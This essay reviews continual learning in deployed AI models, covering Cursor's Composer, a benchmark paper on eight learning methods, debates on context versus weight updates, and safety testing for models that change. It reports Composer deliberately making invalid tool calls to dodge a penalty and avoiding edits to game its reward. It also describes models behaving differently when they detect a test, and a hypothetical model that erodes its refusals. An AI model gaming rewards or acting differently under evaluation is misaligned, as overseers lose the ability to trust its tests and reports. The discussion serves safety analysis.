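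These products have the feedback loop that Kulveit and colleagues found missing in 2023. The model acts, the consequences come back within hours, and the weights change. The loop tests the model as well as updating it, since a rejected suggestion shows that the model misjudged the user. But it tests whether people accept the code, and an accepted edit can still contain a bug.

Composer also learned unwanted behaviors. Cursor at first discarded any attempt that contained an invalid tool call, so on tasks it was likely to fail, the model learned to make invalid calls deliberately to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalize it for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

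The main assistants work differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the columnist Ross Douthat in February 2026 that deployed agents had a fixed set of weights and did not learn continuously. S&P Global (2026) reported the same month that this was true of most generative AI in use. In November, OpenAI was still releasing new weights as named versions such as GPT-6.2 Astra. Developers may use feedback on one version to train the next, so use can affect the weights of these models too, but only after months. Cursor described its schedules in posts from 2025 and March 2026 and may have changed them since.

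### New skills and changing facts

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, argues that researchers have treated two problems as one. The first is adding a skill when a model moves into a new field, while keeping its old skills. The second is removing an outdated belief when a fact changes, while leaving the model's other beliefs alone. A method that is good at the first may be bad at the second, because it works by preserving what the model has already learned.

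The paper tested eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off. Two rewrote the model's instructions or notes without changing the weights, four trained all the weights, and two, including In-place TTT, made small local changes to them.

The model learned three new fields in turn, starting with tool use and moving on to questions about finance and then biology, with 500 examples for each. GEPA, which rewrites the prompt, raised the finance score by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. SDFT was the only method to finish at or above its starting level in all three fields. It trains the model on new examples while pulling it towards the answers its previous version would have given. A developer could recover GEPA's lost gain by saving the finance prompt and loading it whenever a finance question came up.

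To study changing facts, the experimenters compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. At each step the model had to learn 500 changed facts, and they also tested it on unchanged ones. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer, from 0 to 1. SDFT did badly this time, and its score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, at 0.24, but dropped from 0.32 to 0.26 on unchanged ones. Among the methods that trained all the weights, only GRPO, the form of reinforcement learning that compares each attempt with its group's average, improved on changed facts without a matching loss on unchanged ones. It gained only 1.6 points on average. In-place TTT changed both scores very little.

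The paper concludes that prompts alone are not enough in most settings and that models need actual learning. The evidence doesn't support this for facts that change, because none of the eight methods could search when asked a question. None of them scored above 0.24 on recent changes, while a search tool let DeepSeek V3.2 answer most questions about recent news. The case for changing the weights is stronger for skills, which a model can't look up as easily as a name.

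Another experiment in the paper suggests that both approaches can work for skills. Agents had to carry out chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and then applying it. A playbook of written advice raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Training on successful examples from a stronger agent raised an 8-billion-weight model's success rate on chains of that length from zero to 40.0%. On ten-step chains, the trained model succeeded only 6.7% of the time.

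### Whether context can do the same work

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that no amount of context can replace changes to the weights. His example of learning is a program that starts with random weights, plays a video game millions of times and becomes an expert, with each improvement building on earlier ones. A transformer trained to predict the program's moves throughout this process, and then frozen, might imitate the program at any stage it had seen. But to keep improving as the program would, the transformer would have to reproduce the effect of millions of further weight changes in its activations alone. Byrnes accepts that a frozen network may imitate a few steps of learning, but he thinks imitating millions is hopeless in practice.

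Byrnes imagines training a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then putting several textbooks on the subject into its context. He predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books. Eigenvectors make no sense to a reader who doesn't understand matrices, and the model has only a fixed number of layers in which to work through one idea after another. A student would spend weeks on the early chapters, and her brain would have changed by the time she reached the later ones.

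Critics reply that a model's written reasoning removes the limit on depth. They argue that the model can work out what a matrix is, write itself a suitable explanation, and read it when it gets to eigenvectors, and that the stored keys and values partly substitute for changed weights. Byrnes answers that such notes are just more textbook material, which the frozen network has to interpret from scratch for every token.

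This answer overlooks that a good explanation can shorten the work that remains, and that reinforcement learning could train a model to write such explanations for itself. Cotter and Conwell's proof that fixed-weight networks can learn doesn't settle the matter, because Byrnes accepts that suitable networks exist in principle. He doubts only that training would find them or that anyone could afford to run them. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem don't settle it either. Their weights stayed fixed while they built thousands of results on top of each other, but they were working in a branch of mathematics that their training data already covered. Byrnes's experiment would be a fairer test, but he says nobody has done it.

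Others think the distinction will matter little in practice. Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects in 2025 that longer contexts, good retrieval and more computing power would produce systems that look just like continual learners. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, Amodei finds the comparison with human learners an interesting puzzle that probably doesn't matter. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* estimates that about 40 million tokens might hold several months of work experience, if text and audio are enough to capture it. Recording everything on a computer screen for eight months would take about 10 billion tokens.

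Forty million tokens is 40 times the longest context window Anthropic offers. At 320 KiB per token, as in the 70-billion-weight model described earlier, the stored keys and values for a single worker would take up about 13 terabytes, more than 90 times the size of the weights. Newer designs store less per token, and most of the tokens from those months would not need to be in the context at once. Still, somebody might prefer to train an adapter on the experience to avoid storing so much.

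In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast, Sutton and Javed argue that no model could ever know enough to stop learning. Their "big world hypothesis" holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains so many other agents. An agent's knowledge is therefore always approximate, and the agent has to keep adjusting it to the part of the world it is in. For the same reason, they think relying on artificial training data is a mistake. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Human experts would have to solve much of the problem before they could produce the training data, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights.

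Javed counts Cursor's two models as real examples of continual learning but calls the method inefficient. The method averages over thousands of users, so a person who wants to teach a model something specific has to compete with all the others. Most learners have only their own stream of experience, and training a current model on such a stream, one example at a time, erases what it learned earlier.

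They propose two changes. The first gives every weight its own step size:

θᵢ′ = θᵢ − ηᵢ ∂L/∂θᵢ

The system learns the values of ηᵢ along with the weights. Most become tiny, so a new example changes a few weights and leaves the rest almost unchanged. The second is continual backpropagation, an algorithm that keeps adding new units with random weights. Ordinary training draws random weights only at the start, and their variety gradually declines. Further training shows which of the added units are useful.

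Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm, but he and Javed have not yet shown this for a large language model. Javed says that developers could not add the method to an existing model and would have to train a new one from scratch, so that it learned its step sizes together with its knowledge.

Anthropic's Sholto Douglas predicted in 2025 that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. Cursor's frequent updates partly satisfy that description, but they improve one shared model at one kind of task. A model would fully satisfy it if it learned from a single user for months, kept its old skills and dropped beliefs that had become false.

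### Safety tests for a model that keeps changing

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that current safety tests depend on frozen weights. Developers freeze a model after training, and testers examine the same model that users later get. If the weights change during use, the test results describe an earlier version of the model. Laws that separate development from deployment have the same problem.

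The article imagines CodeBot, a programming assistant that passes its tests and then learns from users for six months. It might pick up methods of attack from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. It might also become less willing to refuse, even if nobody attacks it. If most people who object to a refusal have a legitimate purpose, a model that learns from user satisfaction will give in more often. And it might learn to recognise safety tests by their style and behave more carefully in them than elsewhere.

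CodeBot is invented, but Composer gives some support to the second scenario. Its habit of asking questions instead of editing came from ordinary use and a flaw in the reward, and it grew until somebody looked at the figures. There is also evidence for the third scenario. Federico Cassano, who leads research on a later version of Composer, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell when an environment is simulated and behaves differently when it does. Frozen models may do this too, but further training could make the problem worse between one test and the next.

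Cursor's practice also suggests a reply to the Oxford argument, which is that a model can learn from use without its weights changing in the middle of a conversation. Cursor gathers the data, trains a new version and tests it before release, so each set of weights that users meet has passed some tests. But a new version every five hours would mean more than 860 in six months, and experts who probe a model for help with biological weapons cannot repeat their work that often. Cursor describes its own checks as a search for significant regressions, a much narrower purpose.

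One of the Oxford article's proposals is to limit how far a model may drift from the version that testers examined, and to retest it if it drifts further. How drift is measured would matter a great deal. Suppose a model used to refuse a certain dangerous request 99% of the time and now refuses it 1% of the time. The KL divergence between the old and new behaviour on that request is about 4.5. If such requests make up one in 10,000 of the prompts compared, and nothing else has changed, the average divergence is only 0.00045, so the limit would have to apply to dangerous requests separately.

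The article also suggests separating the weights behind safe behaviour from those that learn, and monitoring the parts of the network that produce refusals after each update. Both would require knowing which weights those are, and the article says the tools for this do not exist yet. It compares removing a harmful pattern from the weights to brain surgery, and contrasts this with simply deleting a harmful document from a retrieval system. This contrast is somewhat overstated, because a developer can restore a saved version of the model or remove an adapter, and lose only what the model has learned since.

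Amodei has raised the possibility that developers might keep AI safe partly by not letting models learn continuously. People would then use the same weights that testers had examined. The notes, documents and tools around those weights would still change. An agent with frozen weights and six months of its own notes can behave quite differently from the one in the safety report, so testers would have to examine the notes as well.
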